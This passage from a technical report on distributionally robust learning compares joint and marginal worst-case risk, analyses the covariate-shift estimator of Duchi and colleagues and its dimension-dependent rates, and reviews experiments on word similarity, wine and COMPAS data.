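In the label-flip example with ε = 0.1, the trimmed risk is 0 for the best classifier, 89% for the classifier that fails a hidden tenth, and 100% for the one that fails everybody. Trimming therefore distinguishes classifiers that the untrimmed risk does not. However, the trimmed risk still ranks classifiers by average error, so the zero-one result also applies to it.

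A more serious difficulty is that a neglected minority also has large losses. In the noise-free regression at slope 1, all the nonzero losses come from the minority. Trimming 15% of the data removes the entire group, so the objective falls to 0 even though this model performs worst on that group.

Zhai and colleagues advise choosing an ε at least as large as the true share of outliers. The candidate distributions from which DORO takes the lowest risk then include the clean one, so the result can't exceed the clean population's joint worst-case risk but may be well below it. A low trimmed risk therefore doesn't by itself guarantee good performance on any hidden group. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of trimming to a smoother robust method and aptly calls it an additional "optimistic" layer.

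Methods designed for noisy labels reverse the robust objective. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) searches a divergence ball for the distribution with the lowest loss. This gives less weight to badly fitted cases, assuming that their labels are probably wrong. Robust training gives the same cases more weight because they may represent a neglected group, and we cannot tell from the loss alone which assumption is correct.

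Covariates can help if wrong labels are scattered at random, because cases with similar covariates will mostly have correct labels. They help less when errors are concentrated in particular groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) models this setting by giving each subgroup its own noise rate. The Waterbirds data contain an extreme example, in which three species of landbird are labelled as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* found that these errors made worst-group accuracy look higher after a deliberate shift in the minority group than before it. Once the labels were corrected, accuracy was lower after the shift, as expected. Averaging over the labels for such a species would not reveal the mistake, because they are all wrong in the same way.

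Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that corruption in the training data and a shift in the population at test time need separate treatment. They also warn that divergence balls and the CVaR can amplify outliers. Their method protects against distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For linear models with suitable losses and uncorrupted covariates with bounded covariance, the error grows only as √ε when an adversary corrupts a share ε of the data. But the guarantee covers a different kind of shift, since Duchi and colleagues point out that Wasserstein balls do not protect every subpopulation above a minimum size.

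### When the pessimism is justified

The joint guarantee has an important advantage when an unrecorded trait affects the labels. Suppose a lender's records look identical for a large set of applicants, and the model predicts that all of them will repay. Unknown to the lender, 20% of them belong to a group in which 30% default, while only 5% of the others default. The model's average error is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%.

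At α = 0.2, the marginal worst-case error is also 10%, because everyone has the same recorded covariates. The hidden group's actual error is 30%, so the marginal bound fails. The joint bound of 0.1/0.2 = 50% holds.

The joint risk's guarantee holds for any hidden trait. In a group of share at least α, no combination of covariates, label and trait is more than 1/α times as common as in the whole population. The group's density ratio for the covariates and label alone is an average of these ratios over the trait, so it is also at most 1/α, and the joint risk therefore covers the group.

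Without further information about the trait, the lender cannot safely use a bound below 50%, because the same records could have come from a population in which the hidden group had a default rate of 50% and nobody else defaulted. The joint risk is too pessimistic only for someone who has reason to believe that labels depend on the recorded covariates in the same way in every group. Duchi and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which an unrecorded trait can change the conditional risk by only a limited amount.

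### Three orders of averaging

Some applications need the joint risk even when there is no hidden group. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) compare three quantities that combine averages and tails in different orders in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They call the first "marginal CVaR" because it pools covariates and labels. This report uses the opposite term and calls that quantity the joint worst-case risk.

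In this example, two hospitals count a serious error as a loss of 1 and any other outcome as a loss of 0. In hospital A, the model always makes a serious error on the same identifiable 10% of patients. In hospital B, every patient has a 10% chance of a serious error. With α = 0.1, the three quantities are as follows.

| Order of averaging | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tail of the individual losses (joint risk) | 1 | 1 |
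| Tail of the conditional risks (marginal risk) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of the tails at each covariate value | 0.1 | 1 |

The third quantity is a CVaR over the possible outcomes for each kind of patient, averaged over patients. It reflects uncertainty about an individual's outcome but can miss a neglected group completely, as in hospital A. Löhr and colleagues reject it because small errors on most patients can offset large ones on a few, and because estimating it usually requires the distribution of labels at each covariate value, which is unknown.

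They choose the first because they want to make large errors rare in the whole population, and for that purpose it does not matter whether the errors fall on many kinds of patient or on one. By that standard the two hospitals are equally dangerous. The marginal risk instead shows whether some identifiable group can expect worse results than others, and in that respect the hospitals differ sharply.

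Allowing labels to shift also affects what a model should predict. Löhr and colleagues consider a case with two possible outcomes whose true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the log loss, predicting the true probabilities minimises the expected loss. If only losses above 0.5 count, as can happen in joint CVaR training, the best prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39. A loss of up to 0.5 on the more likely outcome doesn't count, so the model can assign that outcome a lower probability to reduce the loss on the less likely one. This fits the finding by Levy and colleagues that robust training on ImageNet mostly made wrong predictions less confident.

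The marginal risk avoids this distortion. The true probabilities minimise the conditional risk at every covariate value, so they also minimise the marginal risk at every α. Covariate-only robustness therefore changes the best model only when no available model matches the true probabilities everywhere.

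## Estimating the worst risk when only covariates may shift

The marginal worst-case risk is the CVaR of the conditional risk m(x), the expected loss at covariate value x, so estimating it requires some knowledge of m(x). Most datasets have only one label per covariate value. A lender sees each applicant repay or default once, which is a very noisy measure of the applicant's expected loss. Replacing m(x) with these single losses gives the joint risk instead of the marginal one.

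According to Duchi and colleagues, a modeller can either collect several labels for the same covariates or assume that m(x) changes gradually with x and use labels from similar cases instead.

### Several labels for the same case

Replicates are several independent labels for one covariate value. They are easiest to get when people produce the labels, since many annotators can rate the same item. The estimator draws n covariate values, collects r labels for each, averages the r losses at each value, and takes the CVaR of the n averages. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and M, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error is, with high probability, at most of order

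(M/α)/√min(r, n).

Part of this error comes from seeing only n covariate values and shrinks like 1/√n. The rest comes from estimating each conditional risk from r labels and shrinks like 1/√r. The conditional risk's excess over η never changes by more than the conditional risk itself, so the CVaR formula does not amplify an error in an average loss.

Label noise raises the estimate on average, by the same Jensen argument that puts the joint risk above the marginal risk. In the earlier example, where 10% of labels are flipped at random, the best classifier has a marginal worst-case error of 10%. At α = 0.1 and with many covariate values, the estimator gives 100% with one label per value, 28.5% with 10 labels per value and 15.5% with 100.

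The factor 1/α overstates this effect. The weights of a group with share α have a second moment of at most 1/α, so, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, label noise can raise the group's average loss by at most M/(2√(αr)). With α = 0.1, r = 100 and M = 1, this bound is 0.16, while the actual rise in the example is 0.055.

Even so, replicates require many labels. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound of Duchi and colleagues is lowest when r = n. With 10,000 labels, that means only 100 covariate values with 100 labels each, and the error shrinks with the fourth root of the total number of labels. When x describes a unique person, replicates can't be collected, because nobody can observe the same applicant's loan a hundred times. Duchi and colleagues therefore treat replicates as a gold standard that is seldom achievable.

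### Choosing whom to count

With one label per case, the starting point is another way of writing the tail:

E[(m(X) − η)₊] = max over h of E[h(X)(ℓ(θ; X, Y) − η)],

where h can be any function of the covariates with values between 0 and 1. It gives the fraction of cases at x to count towards the worst group. The best choice counts everybody at values where m(x) exceeds η and nobody elsewhere.

The right-hand side contains individual losses rather than the conditional risk. Because h depends only on x, the expectation averages the loss over labels at each x. For any fixed h, a sample with one label per example therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation.

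If every case in the sample has different covariates, h can take a separate value for each one, and the highest sample average comes from counting exactly the cases whose observed loss exceeds η. The search for the best h then returns the joint risk, even though h is formally a function of covariates alone. To prevent this, h must give similar values to cases with similar covariates, so that it can't count a case whose loss is high by chance without also counting similar cases with lower losses.

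### Three restrictions on the search

Duchi and colleagues tried three classes of function. The first uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two cases. It builds h from smooth bumps centred on the data points and limits the size of h with a norm that penalises rapid variation. The second requires h to be Hölder continuous, which means that

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L^(p−1) × ‖x − x′‖^(p−1)

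for some p above 1 and at most 2. At p = 2 this says that h has Lipschitz constant L. Both classes keep h between 0 and 1. The third also uses Hölder functions, but it lets h exceed 1 and limits the average of its q-th power, where q = p/(p − 1). Here p and q play the roles that k* and k played for the Cressie–Read balls.

| Restriction on h | Relation to the true marginal risk | Extra variables in training |
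|---|---|---|
| Kernel functions between 0 and 1 | lower bound | n |
| Hölder functions between 0 and 1 | lower bound | n² |
| Hölder functions with a bounded norm | upper bound if m(x) is smooth | n² |

The first two give lower bounds because they search only some of the permitted functions. The ideal h jumps from 0 to 1 where m(x) crosses η, and a smooth function can't reproduce that jump. A low value may therefore mean only that the worst group has a sharp boundary.

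At p = 2, the bounded Hölder class still protects every group whose density ratio has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/α, because α times that ratio then belongs to the class. This guarantee does not cover a group such as "applicants under 25" if age is a covariate, because the group's density ratio drops to zero at the 25th birthday.

Duchi and colleagues first compared the classes on the noisy regression example, with α = 0.15 and extra covariates unrelated to the label. With 5,000 cases and between 2 and 50 covariates, the kernel method lost the least accuracy as covariates were added, but both Hölder methods had lower worst-case risk overall. With a single covariate, the excess risk of both Hölder methods became negligible as the sample grew, while the kernel method's stayed high. The results were qualitatively the same with Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels.

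The two Hölder methods differed when the modeller had overestimated the size of the smallest group. Only the norm-bounded method still gave reasonable models when trained at α = 0.15 and evaluated at α = 0.05. This is probably because it gives more weight to higher conditional risks, so it still distinguishes between cases inside the worst 15%. Duchi and colleagues chose it for the rest of their work because of these simulations.

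### Why the third restriction gives an upper bound

The norm-bounded class starts from a deliberately larger quantity. The average excess is never larger than its p-norm, so

marginal risk ≤ min over η of { η + (1/α) × (E[(m(X) − η)₊^p])^(1/p) }.

This p-norm can also be written as a search over functions h. The best h is now proportional to (m(x) − η)₊^(p−1), which at p = 2 is the excess. This h rises gradually from zero as m(x) passes η, without the jump that makes the other two classes fail. If m(x) is Lipschitz, h is Hölder continuous, so a search restricted to suitable Hölder functions still finds it.

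The best h must be rescaled to have norm 1, which makes it very steep if the excess is small everywhere. Duchi and colleagues handle this with a small number ε. At p = 2, if the root mean square of the excess is at least ε, the best h has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/ε, and the restricted search gives the exact value. Otherwise the method uses ε in place of the excess. The result is still an upper bound, and it exceeds the intended quantity by at most ε/α.

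The factor 1/α in the bound is larger than necessary. The earlier bound for the smallest Cressie–Read ball covering every group of share α has the same form but with the factor α^(−1/k*), which equals α^(−1/p) here. That bound applies to conditional risks as well as to individual losses.

The difference is large for small groups. In the noisy regression at slope 1, with α = 0.15 and p = 2, the true marginal risk is 1.16. Direct calculation gives a bound of 1.87 with the factor 1/α and 1.33 with the factor α^(−1/2). The first bound is almost as high as the joint worst-case risk of 1.89, so it loses nearly all the advantage of a covariate-only guarantee. The estimator is still a valid upper bound if α^(−1/2) replaces 1/α.

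### The estimator, step by step

On a sample, the search over h has an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. It involves a table B of n × n non-negative numbers, where Bᵢⱼ controls how much loss to move from case i to case j. At p = 2, each evaluation goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss ℓᵢ of every case under the current model.
2. Move loss between cases, so that case i ends with the smoothed loss sᵢ = ℓᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ). The total loss stays the same.
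3. Charge for the moves in proportion to amount and distance. The charge is (L/(εn²)) Σᵢⱼ ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ Bᵢⱼ.
4. Take the root mean square of the excesses (sᵢ − η)₊ and add the charge. If the result is below ε, use ε.
5. Divide by α and add η.

Training minimises the final figure over the model, η and B together. The problem is convex if the loss is convex in the model's parameters. The trained model makes predictions without B.

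Minimising over B removes high loss that can be attributed to chance without a large penalty. Suppose two applicants have identical records and losses of 0 and 1, while another two, with records very unlike the first pair's, both have losses of 0.8. At α = 0.5, the joint worst group contains the applicant with a loss of 1 and one of the applicants with a loss of 0.8. Moving loss within the first pair incurs no penalty because the distance between their records is zero, so both losses can become 0.5. The second pair then has the highest smoothed losses. Reducing them would require moving some loss to distant cases, and if L is high enough, the penalty for doing so exceeds the reduction.

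Each case's training weight is its remaining excess divided by the root mean square of all such excesses. Moving a little more loss from case i to case j is worthwhile only while i's weight exceeds j's by more than (L/ε) times the distance between the two cases. When no worthwhile move remains, the weights satisfy exactly the smoothness condition on h.

At L = 0, there is no penalty for moving loss over any distance. All the smoothed losses can then equal the overall average, and apart from the small ε term the method becomes ERM. As L grows without limit, the penalty for moving loss between different covariate values becomes too large, and if every case has distinct covariates, B goes to zero, which gives the joint objective in its p-norm form. Between these extremes, L determines how different two cases can be before one case's low loss stops counting as evidence about the other. Distances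 also depend on the units of the covariates, so rescaling income from dollars to thousands of dollars changes which applicants count as similar.

For other values of p, the square becomes a p-th power, and L and the distance in the penalty are each raised to the power p − 1. The paper's formula also multiplies the average excess by p − 1, which is an algebraic error. This extra factor has no effect at p = 2, the value used in most of the experiments.

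The method's main practical drawback is the size of B. A dataset of 2,000 cases adds 4 million variables, and one of 100,000 would add 10 billion. In an earlier draft of the same paper, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong note that at p = 2 the training problem is a second-order cone programme, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle. This helps with small datasets but does not reduce the number of variables.

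### Hidden traits with a limited effect

The estimator so far makes no allowance for a hidden trait that affects the labels, as in the earlier lender example. Duchi and colleagues extend it by supposing that an unrecorded trait C can change the conditional risk, but never by more than δ:

|E[ℓ | X, C] − E[ℓ | X]| ≤ δ.

If a group selected on both X and C has a share of at least α, its covariates alone have a density ratio of at most 1/α. Replacing the group's true risk at each x with m(x) changes its average risk by at most δ, so that average is at most the marginal worst-case risk plus δ. In the lender example, the marginal worst-case error was 10%, and the hidden group's default rate of 30% was 20 percentage points above the rate for everyone with the same records. With δ = 0.2, the bound is 30%, which is exactly right, while the joint bound was 50%.

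Adding δ to every model's risk doesn't change which model is best, so this simple bound doesn't help in training. Duchi and colleagues instead make each person's weight the sum of a smooth function of the covariates, h(X), and a second part that can differ from person to person, within a limit set by δ.

At p = 2, the effect on the estimator is a fixed charge. Moving a unit of loss from i to j now costs in proportion to

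(L × distance + 2δ)/ε,

so even a move between people with identical records has a price. When two such people have different losses, the method no longer assumes that luck explains the whole difference, because the hidden trait might explain some of it. At δ = 0 the estimator is the original one. As δ grows, fewer moves are worthwhile, and eventually B is zero and the objective is the joint one.

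δ can't be estimated from the data because C is unrecorded. It is best used in a sensitivity analysis, where a modeller trains with several values of δ and sees how much the model and its estimated risk change. A modeller who can rule out large hidden effects can use a less pessimistic objective than the joint one.

Duchi and colleagues tested this by replacing the noise in the regression example with a hidden variable that shifted the majority's labels by up to 1 in either direction. They trained models at α = 0.1 for several assumed values of δ. They fixed the hidden variable at different levels and estimated the risk in the worst 5% from 2,000 covariate values with 10 labels each. Larger assumed values of δ worked better when the hidden variable had a larger effect, though they describe the match as rough. ERM and the joint method did worse.

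### Simulations without hidden traits

The main simulations used the regression example with 1, 10 or 50 covariates. Duchi and colleagues trained the robust models at α = 0.3, although the true minority share was 0.15, and measured the average conditional risk in the worst 5% of the population. This checks for poor performance on parts of the minority as well as on the whole minority.

With 1 or 10 covariates, the marginal method was substantially better than ERM and the joint method from as few as 500 cases. With 50 covariates it learned more slowly, but it was worse than the joint method only with 100 cases, and it beat both alternatives with more than 1,000. The theoretical error rate worsens quickly as covariates are added, but these results are better than that rate would suggest.

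p = 2 performed better than values closer to 1, even though smaller values of p give a tighter bound on the marginal risk. This may be because the test group was smaller than the one used in training, which favours a method that emphasises the highest conditional risks.

When the size of the worst group at test time varied, the marginal method's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an oracle model, which was trained with known groups to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. ERM and the joint method had substantially higher losses in the tail. The marginal method also beat the joint method across several orders of magnitude of L/ε, so the smoothness setting does not have to be exact.

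In these simulations, Duchi and colleagues chose L/ε using 1,000 held-out cases with 100 replicate labels each. That is 100,000 labels, many more than the few hundred or few thousand cases used for training. The simulations therefore show how well the estimator can perform with a well-chosen L/ε, but a modeller with one label per case would have much less information for choosing it.

### Word similarity

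The first test on real data used the WS353 dataset, which has replicates because 13 people rated each pair of words for similarity from 0 to 10. Duchi and colleagues represented each pair by the difference between its two GloVe word vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from how words are used in text. They predicted the rating with a quadratic function of that difference, and trained on 1,989 individual ratings with an absolute-error loss and α = 0.3.

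The test compared predictions with the average rating for each pair, so disagreement among annotators did not count as model error. All the methods had a low average error, but ERM's errors on about 5% of the test set were so large that its predictions there were close to random. The joint method cut this error by nearly half, and the marginal method reduced it further.

This is the clearest real-data result in favour of the marginal method, but the test was small. The earlier draft by Duchi and colleagues reports 246 averaged ratings in the test set, so the worst 5% contains about 12 word pairs. Estimation was also easier than it would be with a single rating per word pair. Although ratings were not grouped by word pair in training, those of the same pair have identical covariates, so the estimator can easily average their losses. The held-out data used to choose L also had repeated ratings.

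### Training on red wine and testing on white

In the wine experiment, Duchi and colleagues trained linear models to predict quality scores from the chemical measurements of 1,500 red wines, then tested them on white wines. The guarantee does not cover this shift, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones and a white wine may receive a different score from a red wine with the same chemical profile. The theory therefore does not predict which method should do better.

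With α = 0.15 in training, the marginal method had lower error than ERM and the joint method for every size of test group, including the full set of white wines. This held for values of L/ε from 0.1 to 300. Because there were no repeated scores, the test used the joint worst-case risk, which is the joint method's own criterion, but on white wines rather than the red wines used in training. The joint method may have done worse because it fitted the noisiest scores among the red wines, which would be of little use for white ones. The result is encouraging about robustness in practice but provides no evidence for the minimum-size guarantee.

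### Predicting reoffending

The last experiment used COMPAS, the dataset on which joint training performed poorly in the work on outliers described earlier. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss and α = 0.4, using demographic attributes and descriptions of the crimes as covariates. They repeated this over 100 random training-test splits. For each of seven yes-or-no attributes, they measured the error rates among people with and without it and recorded the higher one.

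The table gives this figure for ERM, in per cent, and the change in percentage points under each robust method. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Attribute | ERM error | Marginal, L = 0.001 | Marginal, L = 0.01 | Joint, p = 1 | Joint, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 | +5.8 | +10.0 |
| Young | 44.6 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +4.0 |
| Black | 37.7 | −1.4 | −1.0 | +5.2 | +9.7 |
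| Hispanic | 37.5 | −2.1 | −1.7 | +7.4 | +9.6 |
| Other race | 37.9 | −2.6 | −2.4 | +6.6 | +10.9 |
| Female | 37.5 | −1.9 | −1.5 | +5.9 | +9.2 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | −1.8 | −1.5 | +5.1 | +9.0 |

The joint method raised the worst-group error for every attribute, by 1.2 to 10.9 points. With the marginal method, the change ranged from −2.6 to +1.4 points. According to the paper's text, the largest reduction was 3%, for the split between young and old, but in the table it is 2.6 points, for "other race". For the young attribute, which had by far the highest error under ERM, the marginal method raised the error slightly at both settings. The reported margins of error are about one point, so the smallest changes could be due to chance.

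The earlier draft by Duchi and colleagues also reports larger values of L. At L = 100 the error rose by 2.7 to 10.1 points, close to the joint method with p = 2, as the theory predicts. At L = 10 the error fell by 2.2 points for the young attribute, where ERM did worst, and changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points for the other six. The final table does not include L = 10.

The gains at L = 0.001 are hard to attribute to protecting the worst group. If L here means the ratio L/ε, as in the other experiments, two people who differ in a few yes-or-no attributes must have weights within 0.01 of each other, where ERM gives everyone a weight of 1. Training should then produce nearly the same classifier as ERM. The improvement of one to two points may instead come from differences in how the optimisation ran. The experiment is stronger evidence that the joint method does harm on noisy labels than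 that the marginal method helps neglected groups.

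## How the covariate-only guarantee depends on dimension

The marginal estimator separates bad luck from high expected loss by comparing each case with similar ones, so the sample must contain similar cases. In a sample of a few thousand, most cases have many close neighbours when there are two covariates, but almost none has even one when there are 50, which makes the estimator's guarantee much weaker.

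### The theorem and its rate

Duchi and colleagues prove their main theorem for the norm-bounded estimator under three assumptions:

- Every loss lies between 0 and M.
- For every candidate model, the loss has Lipschitz constant L in the covariates and label together, and the conditional risk has Lipschitz constant L in the covariates.
- The covariates and labels lie in a bounded region, and there are at least two covariates.

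With high probability, the fitted model's marginal worst-case risk is then at most

(lowest p-norm bound) + ε^(q−1)/α + (2B/α) × t,

where t is of order n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)). Here d is the number of covariates, p is above 1 and at most 2, and q = p/(p − 1). The first term is the lowest value that any model achieves on the p-norm upper bound. B depends on ε, L, M and the size of the region. The second assumption usually excludes the zero-one loss, which jumps at the decision boundary.

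At p = 2, the last term shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of covariates, so halving it takes 2^(d+1) times as much data. Halving an error that shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n takes only four times as much. With 10 covariates, halving the term takes 2,048 times as much data, and with 50 it takes 2⁵¹ times as much, or about two quadrillion. Going from 10,000 cases to a million with 50 covariates reduces the term by about 9%.

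The joint criterion does not depend on dimension in this way. The rates that Duchi and Namkoong prove do not have the number of covariates in the exponent, and in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* the size of the model class only multiplies 1/n.

### Why sparse samples matter

The proof relies on the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population. At p = 2, this distance limits how far the average of a smooth function can differ between the two. If the function has Lipschitz constant 1, the difference is at most the distance itself. The argument has three steps:

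1. A function that is smooth enough on the sample points extends to the whole covariate space with the same smoothness and range. Searching over n weights is therefore equivalent to searching over smooth functions h.
2. The search maximises the average of h(X)(ℓ − η)/ε. This quantity is smooth in the covariates and label, so its sample and population averages differ by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance. The limit on the norm of h changes by a similar amount.
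3. A theorem by Fournier and Guillin shows that the Wasserstein distance is of order n^(−1/(d+1)). The extra 1 counts the label, because the loss depends on it too.

The distance shrinks slowly because every part of the population has to move at least as far as the nearest sample point. Suppose 10,000 cases are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains one case on average has sides of 0.01 with two covariates, 0.40 with 10, and 0.83 with 50, which is most of the range of every covariate.

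Duchi and colleagues used evenly spread covariates in their simulations because the Wasserstein distance shrinks most slowly for them. Real covariates are often closely related. If 50 measurements all depend smoothly on three underlying quantities, the cases lie on a three-dimensional surface, and the distances between neighbours shrink as quickly as they would with three covariates.

The Wasserstein argument does have the advantage of covering all sufficiently smooth losses at once, so the theorem holds for every candidate model without an extra term for the number of parameters.

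The theorem's constants, however, are very large. With M = L = 1, a region of size 1, α = 0.15, p = 2 and ε = 0.1, B is about 262 and the last term is about 3,500t. Duchi and colleagues leave some constants in t unspecified. If these are close to 1, then at d = 10 the last term falls below the maximum loss only with about 10³⁹ cases. The theorem shows that the method works given enough data, but it can't be used to certify a model on any real dataset.

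### Two gaps that more data does not close

The theorem compares the fitted model with the best p-norm bound, which can be well above the lowest achievable worst-case risk. Suppose the best available model has a conditional risk of 1 for an identifiable 1% of the population and 0 for everyone else. At α = 0.1, its worst-case risk is 0.1. The table shows the p-norm bound for this model and what is needed to halve the theorem's last term with 10 covariates.

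| p | p-norm bound (true value 0.10) | Data needed to halve the last term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2,048 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 4 million times |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 18 trillion times |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 10³³ times |

As p falls towards 1, the bound approaches the true worst-case risk, but the exponent (p − 1)/(d + 1) approaches zero. At p = 2, replacing the factor 1/α with the smaller α^(−1/2) would lower the bound from 1.00 to 0.32 without changing the exponent, but the bound would still be three times the true value.

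The second gap comes from the smoothing parameter ε. Duchi and colleagues summarize the theorem with the rate n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)) and leave out the term ε^(q−1)/α, which stays the same as n grows if ε is fixed. At p = 2, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.15, this term limits the bias to at most 0.33, and the bias can come close to that. If a model has the same conditional risk for everybody, the objective overstates the risk by ε(1/α − 1), which can be calculated directly and is 0.28 here.

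Shrinking ε as the sample grows removes the bias but makes the last term larger, because B grows like 1/ε² at p = 2. The two terms balance when ε is of order n^(−1/(3(d+1))), and the total error shrinks at the same rate. With 10 covariates, halving the error takes about 9 billion times as much data. For general p, the same calculation gives a rate of n^(−(p − 1)/((p + 1)(d + 1))).

### An upper bound that avoids the slow rate

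Duchi and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed model, the estimator is unlikely to fall far below the true p-norm bound. The exponent in this one-sided result does not depend on d.

At p = 2, let N be the root mean square of the excess of the conditional risk over η, and let N̂ be the estimator's value for it before applying the minimum ε. Their argument leads to the following bound, which holds with high probability for all thresholds at once:

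N ≤ max(ε, N̂ + C × M²/(ε√n)),

where C depends only on the confidence level. Setting ε = n^(−1/4) makes both error terms of order n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as much data for any number of covariates. The published statement instead multiplies N̂ by a factor that does not approach 1 at this choice of ε. Writing the same error as an added term, as here, avoids the problem.

The rate is better because the population has a single best function h, proportional to the excess, that does not depend on the sample. Its sample averages therefore have errors of the usual order, 1/√n. After slight rescaling, h is one of the candidates in the sample search. The search takes the highest value over all candidates, so its result can't be much lower than the value for h.

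The search can still give a result that is much too high, because another candidate may fit the noise. In the earlier example, 10% of labels are flipped at random and the best classifier has an error rate of 10% everywhere. To reproduce the joint worst case, the search must give each flipped case a weight of √10, about 3.2, and every other case a weight of 0. If L/ε = 10, the smoothness condition prevents this only when a flipped and an unflipped case are less than 0.32 apart. With 10,000 evenly spread cases and two covariates, a case near the middle of the cube has about 3,100 others within that distance. With 10 covariates, it has about 0.26 on average, so the search can single out most of the flipped cases. The resulting bound is close to the joint bound of 100%, although the true worst-case error is 10%.

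A safety certificate only has to avoid understating the risk. If a lender must show that no covariate group of share α has an expected loss above 0.3, an upper bound of 0.25 is enough, even if the true figure is 0.1. Training a near-optimal model also requires the bound to be low for good models. If noise raises the bound for good and bad models alike, minimising it may not lead to a good model.

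The certificate also depends on knowing L. If the modeller sets L too low, the search may exclude the best h and the bound can fail. The result covers one model chosen independently of the sample, so a modeller would normally apply it to held-out data. Duchi and colleagues say a version for all models at once is possible but omit the details. They also prove a similar upper bound for hidden traits with a limited effect.

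They conjecture that the faster one-sided rate explains why their method did well in simulations with many covariates. That may be part of the reason, but a valid bound isn't necessarily useful for choosing a model. The simulations were also easier than the worst case, because only one of the 50 covariates affected the label.

### Whether a better method could avoid the cost

Duchi and colleagues do not prove a lower bound that matches their theorem, so the rate's dependence on dimension could come from their estimator or their proof rather than from the problem itself. A direct argument shows that at least some of this dependence is unavoidable.

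Suppose each person has 50 independent yes-or-no attributes, each equally likely to be yes or no, which gives about 10¹⁵ possible records. In one population, a model has a 50% chance of an error on every record. In another, the model is always wrong on a randomly chosen half of the records and always right on the rest. For any α up to one half, the marginal worst-case error is 50% in the first population and 100% in the second.

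As long as no two people in the sample have the same record, the errors look like fair coin tosses in both populations. With 10,000 people, the chance of a repeated record is about 1 in 22 million, so no method can reliably tell the populations apart. A sample needs about 40 million people to have a 50% chance of containing a repeat, and every two additional attributes double that number.

Smoothness does not help here, because different records are at least 1 apart. Both populations therefore satisfy the theorem's assumptions with L = M = 1. Any certificate that is reliable in the second population must almost always give 100% in the first as well, which is no better than the joint bound.

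Choosing a model is just as difficult. Suppose the alternative is to send everybody to a human reviewer, which we count as a loss of 0.75. The model is better by 0.25 in the first population and the reviewer is better by 0.25 in the second, but we can't tell from the data which to choose.

This argument shows that the data requirement can grow exponentially with d, but it doesn't show that n^(−1/(d+1)) is the best possible rate. Results on related estimation problems suggest what may be achievable. *Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals* (2008) gives a rate of n^(−β/(d+2β)) for estimating a whole regression function with smoothness β, where β = 1 corresponds to a Lipschitz function. For estimating the average of the function's square, the rate is n^(−4β/(d+4β)) when β/d is below 1/4, and slower if the distribution of the covariates is unknown and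 too complex. This second rate is relevant because the p = 2 objective contains the average squared conditional risk when the threshold is 0.

The table compares these rates for a Lipschitz conditional risk.

| Quantity | Rate | Data to halve the error, d = 10 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint worst-case risk of a fixed model | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
| One-sided bound at p = 2 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | 16 times |
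| Average squared conditional risk | n^(−4/(d+4)) | 11 times | 12,000 times |
| Whole conditional risk function | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 4,096 times | 5 × 10¹⁵ times |
| Theorem at p = 2, ε fixed (bias remains) | n^(−1/(d+1)) | 2,048 times | 2 × 10¹⁵ times |
| Theorem at p = 2, ε shrinking | n^(−1/(3(d+1))) | 9 billion times | 10⁴⁶ times |

For one fixed model, regressing its losses on the covariates already does better than the last row. The CVaR of the fitted conditional risk differs from the true marginal risk by at most 1/√α times the regression's root mean square error, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, plus ordinary sampling error in the CVaR. This approach estimates the worst-case risk directly, so it has neither the p-norm gap nor the ε bias.

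The true worst-case risk may be harder to estimate than the average square, because the excess has a kink at η. The positive part of any number z is z₊ = (z + |z|)/2, so estimating the average excess essentially amounts to estimating the average absolute value of m(X) − η. *Testing composite hypotheses, Hermite polynomials and optimal estimation of a nonsmooth functional* (2011) studies the average absolute value of many unknown means, each observed once with normal noise. The optimal rates differ markedly from those for smooth quantities. *On Estimation of Lᵣ-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models* (2017) closes a gap between upper and lower bounds for norms of an unknown function, including its average absolute value. Neither paper treats the worst subpopulation.

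The number of minority cases also limits performance, even when the groups are known. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that when two labelled groups have covariates that do not overlap, the excess risk is at least of order n_min^(−1/3), where n_min is the number of minority cases, even with unlimited majority data. The exponent is the same as for estimating a Lipschitz function of a single covariate. A hidden 5% group has about 500 members in a sample of 10,000, and if its covariates are distinctive, the other 9,500 cases may provide little information about it.

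*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives newer upper and lower bounds for regression when the covariates have different distributions in training and testing. These bounds apply to a given pair of distributions, not to the worst subpopulation. For subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the population, the shift alone can raise the regression's root mean square error by a factor of at most 1/√α, whatever the dimension d.

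### What happens without smoothness

With continuous covariates and no smoothness assumption, the coin-toss problem arises at every sample size, because no two people have exactly the same record. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves the corresponding result for prediction intervals.

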